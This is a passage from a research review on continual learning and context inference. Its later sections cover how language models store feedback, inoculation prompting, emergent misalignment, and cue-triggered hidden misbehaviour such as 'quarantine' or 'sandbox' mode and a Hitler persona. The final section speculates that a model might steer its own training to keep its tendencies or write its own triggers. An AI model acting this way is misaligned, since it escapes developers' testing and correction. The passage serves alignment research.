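Lu and colleagues tested the designs on four polynomials, each the sum of a term common to all four and a term of its own. Each model trained on one polynomial at a time. They repeated the experiment 100 times with new polynomials and compared LCNet and SEM with an ordinary network that received the context signal as an input.

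| Model | Forgetting of earlier polynomials | Faster learning of later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shared network | Severe | Yes |
| LCNet | Slight | Yes |
| SEM | None | No |

LCNet seems to have stored the common and individual terms in different places. When the researchers cut the connection from the context vector to the hidden layer after training, the network produced the common term.

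If the part common to all tasks takes S examples to learn and the part specific to each task takes I examples, K separate networks need K(S + I) examples in total. An ideal shared network needs S + KI. With S = 80, I = 20 and K = 4, the separate networks need 400 examples and the shared network needs 160. The saving disappears if the tasks have nothing in common, and shrinks if the shared network forgets old tasks and has to relearn them.

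The experiment tests storage much more than detection. Each task's context signal was a string of 128 binary digits, 10% of which were flipped at random. A noisy copy differed from its own task's string in about 13 digits and from another task's in about 64, so the models could hardly confuse the tasks. Lu and colleagues deliberately made the signal easy to read so that only the designs would affect the results.

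They also tried LCNet on 25 hours of video of everyday activities, with no separate context signal. The times when it switched from one cause to another correlated with the points where people marked the end of one activity and the start of the next. SEM 2.0, an improved version of SEM, matched people slightly better than LCNet did. SEM 2.0 recovers some of the benefit of sharing between causes by training a general network on all its experience and using a copy as the starting point for each new cause, but it still stores a whole network per cause. As Pan and colleagues point out, an agent with unlimited resources could keep all its data and a separate model for every task, but continual learning is supposed to work with limited resources.

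### Using test actions to choose a context

Jia, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRE*, developed a controller for simulated bodies that infers its context without labels. It has room for six contexts, each with its own controller and its own models of what actions do and how well they turn out. Choosing a context takes several steps:

1. After an action, every established context predicts the outcome and the change in what the controller observes. SPIRE records the size of each prediction's errors, e.
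2. It adds the new errors to a running average for each context, E ← 0.9E + 0.1e.
3. It compares each average with that context's usual errors. The score S is zero if they are no larger than usual, and rises as they grow.
4. It turns the scores into beliefs, b_i = exp(−S_i) / Σ exp(−S_j).
5. If another context fits persistently better, if no context fits, or if outcomes are unusually poor, SPIRE requests test actions. It doesn't change context on its beliefs alone.
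6. It makes up to 24 test actions, compares the results with its records for known contexts, and then keeps the current context, retrieves another or creates a new one.

The running average follows the same rule as the single-number learner with a learning rate of 0.1, so it takes about seven steps to move halfway to a new error level. If two contexts have scores of 0.2 and 2.2, SPIRE gives the better one a belief of 88%. These beliefs compare only known contexts with one another, so one can get a high belief even if none fits well. SPIRE therefore also checks for errors that no known context explains.

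Each test action pushes along one axis of movement, alternating between the positive and negative directions. If a target is on the right, pushing right yields more reward than pushing left, while pushing up yields about as much as pushing down. SPIRE stores this pattern as the context's signature. It stops learning during the test, so the results don't alter any stored controller.

The body returns to the same resting position every 128 steps, and the controller's observations there are the same in every task. The controller therefore has to take test actions to find out which task it is in, as in the arena with a hidden reward.

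SPIRE can also combine old skills. When it creates a context, it adds the signatures of each pair of established contexts and looks for a pair whose sum points in nearly the same direction as the new signature. For example, if the signatures for targets to the right, above and to the left are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), then the signature for a target to the upper right, (1, 1), matches the sum of the first two exactly. SPIRE then runs read-only copies of both controllers, so new learning can't overwrite the old skills, and trains a smaller correction on top.

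### What SPIRE's experiments show

Jia and colleagues used three kinds of control: moving a point to a target, posing a three-jointed arm and holding a body in place against a hidden force. They did eight runs for each kind, and every run consisted of tasks A, B, X, C and then A again, with 640 steps per task. Task C combined the demands of A and B, and X had different demands.

In all 24 runs, SPIRE used a separate context for each of the four tasks and went back to A's original context when A returned. It spent about 98% of the final phase in that context. It also learned C faster than an untrained copy of itself, reaching a set score in an average of 66.00 steps rather than 109.25, about 40% fewer. When the researchers removed the copied controllers for A and B, performance early in C dropped in every run. Removing the controller for X, which SPIRE had not selected, made no difference.

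Jia and colleagues compared SPIRE with seven methods: a plain recurrent network; EWC and synaptic intelligence, each in one version that detected changes itself and another that was given the true task starts; a replay method; and Gradient-MOSAIC, which chooses among four modules by their prediction errors. They measured how much earlier training improved each method's score early in C. For each run, they compared SPIRE with the best of the five methods that had no task information. SPIRE's average gain was 0.139, and the best alternative's was 0.058. SPIRE did better in all eight runs with the moving point, seven with the arm and five with the hidden force.

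SPIRE's advantage in remembering A was much less clear. Soon after A returned, the plain recurrent network scored between 6% and 9% below its earlier level, depending on the kind of control, but by the end of the phase it had passed that level in all three. SPIRE lost nothing on average in the first two kinds of control. With the hidden force, it was still 4.9% below its earlier level at the end, the worst result of any method. These tasks caused little lasting forgetting even in a network with no protection against it, so they are a weak test of whether separate contexts prevent forgetting.

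Jia and colleagues then disabled parts of SPIRE in new runs. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, soon after A returned and early in C.

| Version | Point: A returns | Point: early C | Force: A returns | Force: early C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One context for everything | 0.577 | 0.169 | 0.831 | 0.494 |
| No combining of old skills | 0.864 | 0.553 | 0.825 | 0.484 |
| Full SPIRE | 0.864 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.714 |

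Separate contexts helped the moving point recover its old behaviour but made almost no difference to recovery against the hidden force. Combining old skills sped up learning in both cases without affecting recovery. SPIRE sends its commands through simulated neurons that communicate in brief pulses. Removing the connections among these neurons changed the early scores on C by less than 0.01.

The 40% saving comes from a favourable case, because C was built from A and B, the kind of relationship SPIRE searches for. SPIRE would have nothing to combine if a new task were unrelated to any pair of old ones. The controllers also had only four to eight numbers to observe and two or three to choose at each step, with very little random noise.

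The timing of the task changes also helped, because they all happened when the body returned to rest, where SPIRE automatically runs a test once a context has proved stable. It still had to distinguish these changes from the more frequent returns to rest with no change of task. SPIRE would have to detect a mid-movement change from its slower running averages, and the old context would keep learning from the new task until it did. A context also needs at least 448 updates before SPIRE can treat it as stable. The 640-step tasks were long enough for this, but shorter ones might not be.

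### Carrying the context in recurrent memory

A system can also adapt to a regime without keeping a list of contexts. Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, developed 3RL, which Dick and colleagues later compared with SWOKS. In 3RL, a recurrent network condenses the latest observations, actions and rewards into a set of activations, z. The policy uses z and the current observation to choose an action. If the same action begins to earn a different reward, z changes, and the policy can respond before any weight changes.

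3RL guards against forgetting by replaying stretches of earlier experience. Each stretch includes the rewards that came before each action, so the network can in principle learn to act differently after different rewards. This avoids a problem in Denker and Gepperth's experiment, where old trials with the red cube contained nothing to show that they came from a different regime. But Caccia and colleagues didn't test a direct reversal like the one in that experiment.

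3RL was tested on two sequences of simulated robot-arm tasks, one with 10 tasks and one with 20. Over eight runs, it outperformed all the other continual learners, including those that received task labels. On the longer sequence, it was the only method to match a version that trained on all 20 tasks together. Giving its recurrent network a task label did not improve its performance.

3RL did better without task labels than other methods did with them. The tasks shared movements such as reaching, grasping and pushing. Caccia and colleagues' explanation is that a method can learn from recent experience which movements a task has in common with others, while an arbitrary task number doesn't indicate this. They also found less conflict between gradients in 3RL, and methods with less conflict tended to perform better. This correlation supports their explanation but doesn't establish it.

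Another method used for comparison had a separate output layer for each task and no labels, so it acted with whichever layer was most confident. Confidence doesn't reliably identify the regime, because one layer might have learned to press the lever when the light comes on and another to leave it alone, and both could be equally confident. The method also used the most optimistic estimate of future reward. For the light, this would always select the layer that predicts 0.9, even in the bad regime.

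The results provide little evidence about returning regimes, because no task came back during training. The researchers instead tested the agent on all the tasks. Their replay scheme used task boundaries to separate old experience from new so that it could give extra weight to the current task, but Caccia and colleagues say that favouring recent experience would serve the same purpose.

### Adapting without changing any weights

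In-context reinforcement learning goes further and freezes the weights after training. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define it as adaptation through a record of experience that the model receives as input. With fixed weights θ, the policy is

π_θ(a | o, C)

where a is the action, o the current observation and C the record. C may contain past actions and rewards, demonstrations, retrieved memories or summaries. When new feedback enters the record, it changes the network's activations and so its next action, but leaves the weights as they were.

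A model has to learn in advance how to improve from feedback. In one method, algorithm distillation, researchers train a model on histories of another algorithm learning many tasks. Each history starts with poor choices and ends with good ones, so in learning to predict the next action, the model also learns how choices improve with feedback. Given a history from a new task, it can continue to improve the choices.

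Run and Ding suggest a test of whether a model learns from its record. The researcher gives the model the same observation with two different records and checks whether its action changes in the direction each record supports. A model that ignores its record will fail, even if it performs well on average.

New feedback can't overwrite such a model's weights, but old feedback can still skew its inferences. Suppose the model encodes the two regimes for the light but treats its whole record as coming from one of them. The record contains 18 rewards and 2 omissions. Each omission cancels one reward, so after a switch it takes 16 omissions in a row for the model to rate the two regimes equally likely. The earlier learner, which allowed for switches, assigned 89% probability to the new regime after three omissions.

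Keeping only the last ten trials would cut the 16 omissions to about five, but it would also discard lessons that might become useful again. A model that learned about both regimes in training would lose little, because it only has to recognise which one applies. The loss is greater when the lesson exists only in the record. For example, an agent that took fifty visits to find a reward among a hundred places would have to search again once the record of its discovery was gone.

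Run and Ding therefore judge each item in the record by its effect on current decisions. An item's value is the expected future reward when the model can see it, minus the expected reward when it can't. An old reward for pressing the lever has negative value in the bad regime and becomes useful again when the good regime returns. Its value depends on the regime rather than on its age or its similarity to the present situation.

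### Wrong retrieval, duplicate contexts and full memory

A system that retrieves memories by similarity can easily retrieve the wrong one. The light looks the same in both regimes, so a search for similar situations returns both rewarded and unrewarded trials. Including the latest rewards in the search would help, but right after a switch those rewards still come from the old regime. When retrieval also determines which weights are updated, an error does lasting damage, as in the example where leaving c at 1 erased what the system had learned about the bad regime.

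Context labels are more likely to be wrong when conditions change smoothly. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* applies a change-point detector to conditions that vary continuously. Slightly increasing the detector's sensitivity produced 34 change points, none of which marked a meaningful boundary. Agents that relied on wrong labels like these performed poorly.

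The paper's alternative, LCPO, needs no labels. While it trains on new experience, it looks for stored experiences from clearly different conditions and keeps the policy's choices in those cases almost unchanged. In one demonstration, the shortest path through a small grid crossed a square that sometimes held a trap. A standard algorithm forgot the short path while the trap was there and needed about 2,000 rounds of training to recover after the trap was gone. LCPO recovered almost at once. However, the agent could see whether the trap was active. If the reward rule changed with no visible sign, LCPO could not detect that the old experiences came from different conditions, and it could overwrite the old behaviour.

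When a system creates a new context for a regime that already has one, it divides the evidence about that regime between duplicate contexts. If 40 trials with the light are split equally between two contexts, each estimate of a payoff of 0.9 has a typical error of about 0.067, compared with 0.047 for a single context with all 40. The duplicates also compete whenever the regime returns, since both predict it equally well.

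LCNet compares every known context before choosing one and cannot merge contexts that turn out to be the same, so each false alarm permanently adds another context to compare. Lu and colleagues suggest giving related contexts similar vectors instead of random ones, which might allow merging and let learning from old contexts help with new ones. But similar vectors would not be perpendicular, so some interference would return. To reduce the number of comparisons, a system could run the full comparison only when its prediction errors are high, or retrieve a context it used before in similar circumstances.

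Memory limits affect the designs differently. A gated network has no fixed number of places for contexts, but each weight serves more tasks as tasks are added. With 80% of units switched off, an average weight between the hidden layers serves 4 tasks out of 100 and 20 out of 500. In Masse and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell slowly as more tasks shared each weight. SPIRE has six places for contexts and can create a new context only while one is free. A seventh regime would presumably have to reuse another regime's context and could overwrite it. The SPIRE experiments needed only four contexts, so they never reached this limit.

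A system with a full memory could make room by discarding a context, preferably one that is easy to relearn or unlikely to return. But it has to use its own history of contexts to estimate how often each regime returns, and false alarms or duplicate contexts would make that estimate too high or too low.

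## Where language models store new feedback, and whether it holds outside training

A language model can store new feedback in the current conversation, in saved notes or in its weights. The location affects how long the feedback lasts, where it applies and how easily someone can undo it.

### Conversation, notes and weights

Suppose a model normally writes dates with the month first, and a user asks for the day first. For the rest of that conversation, the request is part of the text the model reads before each answer. The weights don't change, so the model puts the month first again in the next conversation.

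A correction lasts longer if the system saves it as a note, such as "use day-first dates", and adds the note to the user's later prompts. OpenAI introduced such notes in ChatGPT in 2024, and Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic released in 2025, reads a file of project notes when a session starts. Neither method changes the model's weights, and users can edit or delete the notes. But notes can go out of date, like the old collision records in Denker and Gepperth's replay buffer. If the user moves to a company that puts the month first, the model will keep using the wrong format until someone corrects the note.

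Training on the correction changes the weights, which the model uses in every conversation. If all users share those weights, the model can choose correctly between the two formats only when something in the prompt distinguishes them, such as the user's name or the kind of document. Training may also tie the new format to an incidental feature of the prompt, so the model uses it in the wrong places.

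When stored feedback conflicts, the model's response depends on how it was trained to treat text in its prompt. A saved note and a request in the conversation both reach the model as text, so it must have learned to follow the more recent request. What the model's weights encode can also override the prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions, for code that would pass a given test but fail on other inputs. None of their prompts made it write such code.

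### Learning the capitals without the Spanish

Prompts also affect what a model learns from training. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems after rewriting all the answers in Spanish and capital letters. When they tested the model on ordinary questions, it used both Spanish and capitals.

In another run, they added the line "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out of the test. This time the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. The line accounted for the Spanish, so mainly the capitals carried over. When the line was about capitals instead, the model learned Spanish and almost never used capitals. But the method isn't perfectly selective. In GPT-4.1, the line about Spanish also weakened the habit of using capitals, although this didn't happen in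 a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Tan and colleagues propose that the line makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. A simple calculation shows how this could work. If the language is treated as a single choice, and the model gives Spanish probability p, each training step raises the model's internal score for Spanish in proportion to the prediction error, 1 − p. If p is 0.01 without the line and 0.95 with it, the line cuts that error from 0.99 to 0.05 but leaves the error for capitals as large as before.

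To test whether such lines work through what the model already knows, Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when its prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" suppressed the Spanish about as well as an explicit line about Spanish did, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the capitals. A recently learned association can therefore substitute for an explicit instruction, though not reliably.

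The practical aim is to prevent unwanted side effects. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may also give harmful advice or express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations, which is known as emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. The models still learned to write insecure code, but they showed much less emergent misalignment. A control prompt that discussed writing code but not the errors in it had no such effect. Training data that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some misalignment, which the "malicious, evil assistant" line reduced too.

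### How much of the training carries over

An appendix by Wichers and colleagues gives a way to measure how far learning with a prompt extends beyond it. Let T(M, C) be how strongly model M shows a trait in context C. M₀ is the model before fine-tuning, and M_s is the model after fine-tuning with an added prompt s. C₀ is a neutral context, and C_s is one that includes the prompt. The ratio

k = [T(M_s, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀)] / [T(M_s, C_s) − T(M₀, C_s)]

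compares the effect of training in the neutral context with its effect in the prompted one. If k is 1, training changes the trait equally in both. If k is 0, the change appears only with the prompt.

Suppose training brings the trait up to the level in the data, T*, whenever the prompt is present. Its level in the neutral context is then

T(M_s, C₀) = T(M₀, C₀) + k[T* − T(M₀, C_s)]

Suppose a model scores 0 out of 100 for both Spanish and capitals, and the training data score 100 for both. The prompt about Spanish raises the model's Spanish score to 95 before training and doesn't affect capitals. If everything the model learns carries over to the neutral context (k = 1), the trained model scores 5 for Spanish and 100 for capitals there. If only 40% carries over (k = 0.4), it scores 2 and 40. A prompt can therefore suppress a trait by eliciting it before training, which leaves little to learn,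 or by confining what the model learns to contexts that include the prompt, which also suppresses traits the developer wants.

Wichers and colleagues estimated k in GPT-4.1 mini. They fine-tuned it on responses with two traits, such as playfulness and brevity, while asking for only one of them, and measured the change in eight traits. Across 32 combinations, k was close to 1, and a bit lower for large effects. But the two contexts differed by a single adjective ("Write a playful response" and "Write a response"), so a more distinctive prompt might well give a lower k.

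The equation also explains why the method sometimes fails. It worked when the researchers asked for brevity during training, and the model learned playfulness but hardly any brevity. But when the data were empathetic and playful and they asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait well. Playful responses tend to be empathetic too, so the request had already elicited some of the empathy that the model was meant to learn from training.

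The equation fits other results less well. In four comparisons, prompts that elicited more of an unwanted trait before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the prompts that had failed to make Qwen 2 cheat on tests still reduced cheating when Wichers and colleagues used them in training. Under the equation, a prompt that elicits nothing before training can help only by lowering k.

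### How a fixed prompt can confine a trait

A model can learn to show a trait more strongly when a certain line is in the prompt, even if the line has nothing to do with the trait. Suppose the trait's strength is b + d, where b always applies and d applies only when the line is present. Both weights start at 0, and every training example includes the line and shows the trait at strength 1. Training raises both weights equally until each reaches 0.5, so the trait drops to half strength when the line is removed. If the examples instead use a thousand different lines equally often, each with its own weight, b reaches 0.999 and the trait hardly depends on any of the lines.

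*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from earlier that year in which training with a fixed prompt tied both wanted and unwanted traits to that prompt. In several of the seven setups, even training with an unrelated prompt weakened a trait when the prompt was later removed. Using many rewordings of a relevant prompt instead of one usually made more of the wanted trait carry over, but often more of the unwanted trait did too. The evidence is uneven, since each condition was run only once. In the Spanish-and-capitals setup, unrelated prompts made the traits carry over better.

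Accidental confinement also can't fully explain inoculation. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated prompts suppressed unwanted traits much less than relevant ones did, and Tan and colleagues got no benefit from a meaningless string of symbols. When inoculation succeeds, the prompt's meaning seems to account for most of the suppression, with confinement adding an amount that varies by case.

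### Misalignment that returns with a cue

If a model has tied bad behaviour to some feature of its training prompts, tests without that feature will miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in models given one of three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad data with benign data, fine-tuning on benign data afterwards, or changing the training prompts to make the bad behaviour seem acceptable. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, with and without a cue that resembled the training data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers; the figures for fish recipes are for a single question.

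| Training | Model | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0 | 8.7 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4o | Request to answer as a Python string | Under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | Request to answer as a Python string | Under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | Request to answer as a Python string | Near 0 | 0.41 |
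| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Question framed as class material | Near 0 | 7.1 |

The cues alone don't explain these results. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the Python request, and GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost none with the class-material framing. The effect also varies between models. When GPT-4o was trained on the same teaching requests as GPT-4.1, only 0.3% of its answers to the class-material questions were misaligned.

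The earlier network that predicts w₀ + w₁c shows how benign data can hide a trait without removing it. Suppose the output is the amount of bad behaviour, and c is 1 for prompts that look like coding tasks and 0 for ordinary conversation. Training on insecure code alone raises both weights to 0.5, so the output is 1 on code and 0.5 in conversation. Mixing in benign conversations moves w₀ to 0 and w₁ to 1, which removes the bad behaviour from conversation but leaves the output on code at 1.

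If the benign conversations come afterwards, they lower w₀ to 0 and leave w₁ at 0.5. Dubiński and colleagues likewise suggest that fine-tuning has a general effect and one tied to context, and that the remedies mostly remove the general one. But later benign training worked much better in their experiment than in this small network. The 10,000 benign chats removed most of the conditional misalignment too, leaving only about ten misaligned answers in 2,400 (0.41%), concentrated in two of the eight questions.

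Training with an inoculation prompt left misaligned behaviour easier to trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models later gave misaligned answers under prompts as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

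Another experiment mixed 90 training examples that matched details of Hitler's biography with 3,000 benign ones. The 90 examples shared an unusual answer format. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the line, seven of them used the name in at most 1% of answers. With the line restored, the models in which inoculation had worked used the name nearly every time.

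Other prompts also brought the name back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never used it and others used it 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" worked as a trigger. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts restored the persona, so the range of triggers depends heavily on how the inoculation prompt is worded.

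These experiments mostly trained models on answers the models had not written themselves. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported using inoculation prompting to train Claude, after the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in tests with reinforcement learning. In that training, the model learned from its own answers and wrote out its reasoning, so Dubiński and colleagues tested each feature separately, without reinforcement learning.

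Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for these but also for truthful, helpful responses to everything else. With that prompt in place, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers (on-policy training), compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. The newly trained weights had partly overridden the explicit instruction to be truthful and helpful elsewhere. After on-policy training, related and opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment in GPT-4.1, but on-policy training didn't substantially help Qwen3-32B.

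Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on responses that another model had written without reasoning, and 3.1% of the time after training on responses that included reasoning. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the final answers, the rate was 6.3%, so the reasoning text itself accounts for only part of the improvement.

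### A boundary that nearby words can cross

An invented word might keep new training separate better than ordinary words do, because it has no earlier associations. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, using a model with 120 billion parameters. They added a new token to its vocabulary and trained the model on documents about AI systems that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the token, and behave normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky medical, financial and sports advice, with prompts that used the token to place it in that mode.

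Without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model that had received the same fine-tuning prompts but not the documents. On six tests of broader misalignment, the average rates were 17% and 41%. O'Brien and colleagues then told the model that it was "an AI assistant in X mode", replacing X with an ordinary word.

| Mode named in the prompt | Risky advice (%) | Broader misalignment (%) |
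|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 17 |
| Sandbox | 38 | 27 |
| Simulation | 43 | 33 |
| Quarantine | 51 | 37 |

The word "quarantine" brought risky advice back to about the level of the model that had never seen the documents. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts had produced such advice only 0% to 2% of the time. None of these prompts contained the token, so the fine-tuning had linked the bad behaviour to a range of related words as well.

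Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and rose when the researchers used much more. The method didn't work consistently in a model with 30 billion parameters and had mixed results in one with 550 billion. Ordinary inoculation prompting, with 64 rewordings of the prompt, led to less risky advice and about the same level of broader misalignment.

### Clean examples under varied prompts

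Ordinary inoculation gives the model no examples of how to behave without the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues address this with stratified inoculation prompting. They take a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, and give them varied prompts, including neutral instructions, unrelated statements and lines that reject the unwanted trait. All other examples get the usual inoculation prompt.

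In the b + d model, the clean examples push the unwanted trait's general weight, b, towards zero. They push the general weight of the wanted trait, which appears with and without the inoculation prompt, away from zero. The neutral prompts need to vary because a single one might itself become a cue.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested six pairs of traits in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with three runs per condition. One pair was answering in French and using capitals, and another was using technical terms and giving harmful financial advice. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of training. In all six cases, the unwanted trait appeared less often than with ordinary inoculation when prompts didn't request it. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average than with ordinary inoculation. The improvement extended to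 kinds of prompts absent from training. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three cases that involved harmful advice.

Repeating clean examples helps by itself, so the researchers gave ordinary inoculation the same repeated examples. It improved but still did worse than the stratified version, which is good evidence that the choice of prompts matters. Mistakenly putting examples with the unwanted trait into the clean set caused more leakage, while mistakenly inoculating clean examples made little difference, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

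Researchers have tested the method only in controlled experiments where they knew exactly which examples were clean. Across prompts that didn't request the unwanted trait, the trait still appeared more than in models trained only on clean data. The inoculation prompt also still brought out the trait, though replacing half of the inoculated bad examples with clean ones reduced this effect by roughly half.

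### Does the model infer a latent cause?

These results resemble renewal, in which an extinguished response returns when an animal leaves the place where extinction happened. They may occur because a language model attributes unusual training answers to a latent cause, such as an evil character or a quarantine mode, and keeps its ordinary behaviour separate. The prompt would determine how probable each cause is, much as the instruction activates abilities in Sun and colleagues' formula. This would explain why relevant prompts inoculate better than unrelated ones, and why "You are Bob" works once the model has learned that Bob speaks Spanish. It would also explain why a cue from coding tasks can bring out hostility or dangerous advice that never appeared in the training data, since the cue would make an evil character more probable, and such a character would behave in all these ways.

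Simple associations with features of the prompt can explain much of the same evidence. Suppose the strength of a trait is b + Σ w_i f_i, where b is the baseline strength, f_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the feature's learned weight. After the first stage of training, "You are Bob" has a large weight for Spanish, so the later Spanish answers cause little prediction error. If earlier training has linked different kinds of bad behaviour, strengthening one will strengthen the others.

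Associations explain the opposite prompts more naturally than an inferred cause does. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" shares several words with the line used in training, so it should activate some of the same weights. If the model had inferred a cause from the instruction's meaning, the word "never" should count as evidence against that cause. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, telling the model it was not in quarantine mode often still brought out bad behaviour.

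O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on documents in which the token had nothing to do with bad behaviour. In some documents the token didn't change the AI's behaviour, while in others it made the AI relate everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge. After fine-tuning on risky advice, misalignment without the token still fell by an average of 9 points on risky advice and 13 points on the broader tests. These documents gave no cause for bad behaviour, so such an explanation can't account for this part of the effect. But documents about unsafe behaviour generally worked better, and in reinforcement learning the harmless topics failed to confine the misalignment, so the content of the documents also matters.

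None of this rules out latent causes, because a learner could infer them from words instead of meaning. The two accounts are hard to separate when the prompt contains the cue, since in both the prompt can determine the behaviour. A better experiment would make the model infer the regime from feedback.

An experimenter could write 200 questions with two possible answers each and invent two regimes that always disagree about which answer is correct. Each training conversation would come from one regime but wouldn't be labeled with it, and its feedback would be right 90% of the time. Some pairs of questions would never appear in the same conversation. In the test, the model would get feedback on one question from such a pair and then answer the other.

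A learner that infers the regime, starting from even odds, should be 90% sure after one piece of feedback and 99% sure after two that agree. It should answer the other question accordingly. A learner that has only direct associations between things it has seen together would have no basis for an answer and would stay near 50%.

The experimenter would then train the model on new answers to some questions in one regime and test the same questions in the other. Latent-cause models predict that answers in the other regime will change little, because the new feedback belongs to a different cause. If the regimes share the associations that training alters, answers should shift in both. This second step matters because a model could infer the regime correctly within a conversation and still overwrite the other regime's answers during training.

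### Learning in use and changing values

A model's values here are its lasting tendencies to pursue some outcomes and avoid others across many situations. If a model kept training while people used it, those tendencies could change after its developers had tested it. The experiments above are relevant, but none of them involved a model that learned during use, so the arguments about such learning are partly conjecture.

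The best-supported concern is that narrow feedback can have broad effects. Fine-tuning on insecure code changed how models answered unrelated questions, and Dubiński and colleagues still found conditional misalignment when only 5% of the training data were insecure code. It is conjecture that feedback from ordinary users would contain enough bad examples to do the same. Users might reward flattery or shortcuts, but they would also reward much honest and useful work. If good feedback dominated, the mixing experiments suggest that any remaining misalignment might appear only with certain cues.

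That would make it harder to detect. Testing a model before release can't cover later changes, so developers would have to repeat their tests. Dubiński and colleagues argue that someone who doesn't know what bad data a model has seen is unlikely to guess its cues. If a model learned while in use, its training data would include conversations that no developer had read.

Saved notes are safer in one respect, because a developer or user can inspect them and remove a bad one without retraining the model. But a note is also part of the prompt, so it could trigger hidden behaviour. The phrase "sandbox mode" nearly doubled the rate of risky advice from O'Brien and colleagues' model. A note about a user's software sandbox might have a similar effect on a model with the same hidden behaviour. This is conjecture, since their tests used short instructions about the model's mode, not notes from real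 work.

More speculatively, a capable model might influence its own training. If it could tell which answers would change its weights, it might choose answers that preserved its existing tendencies. It might also write a cue that put it in a context where it had learned to misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues chose a special token with this second possibility in mind, because developers can prevent a model from generating it. Their experiments don't show that a model would try this, and blocking the token wouldn't stop a model from writing "quarantine".

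A change in a model's values could also be an improvement, because people could correct faults that a model unable to learn in use would keep. But corrections may be as tied to context as bad behaviour is. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests where the model carried out tasks. Correcting a model only in conversation could therefore leave its behaviour on tasks largely unchanged. Varied prompts, like those in Dymkiewicz and colleagues' stratified inoculation, might help a correction carry over, although they didn't test the method on a model that was learning in use.
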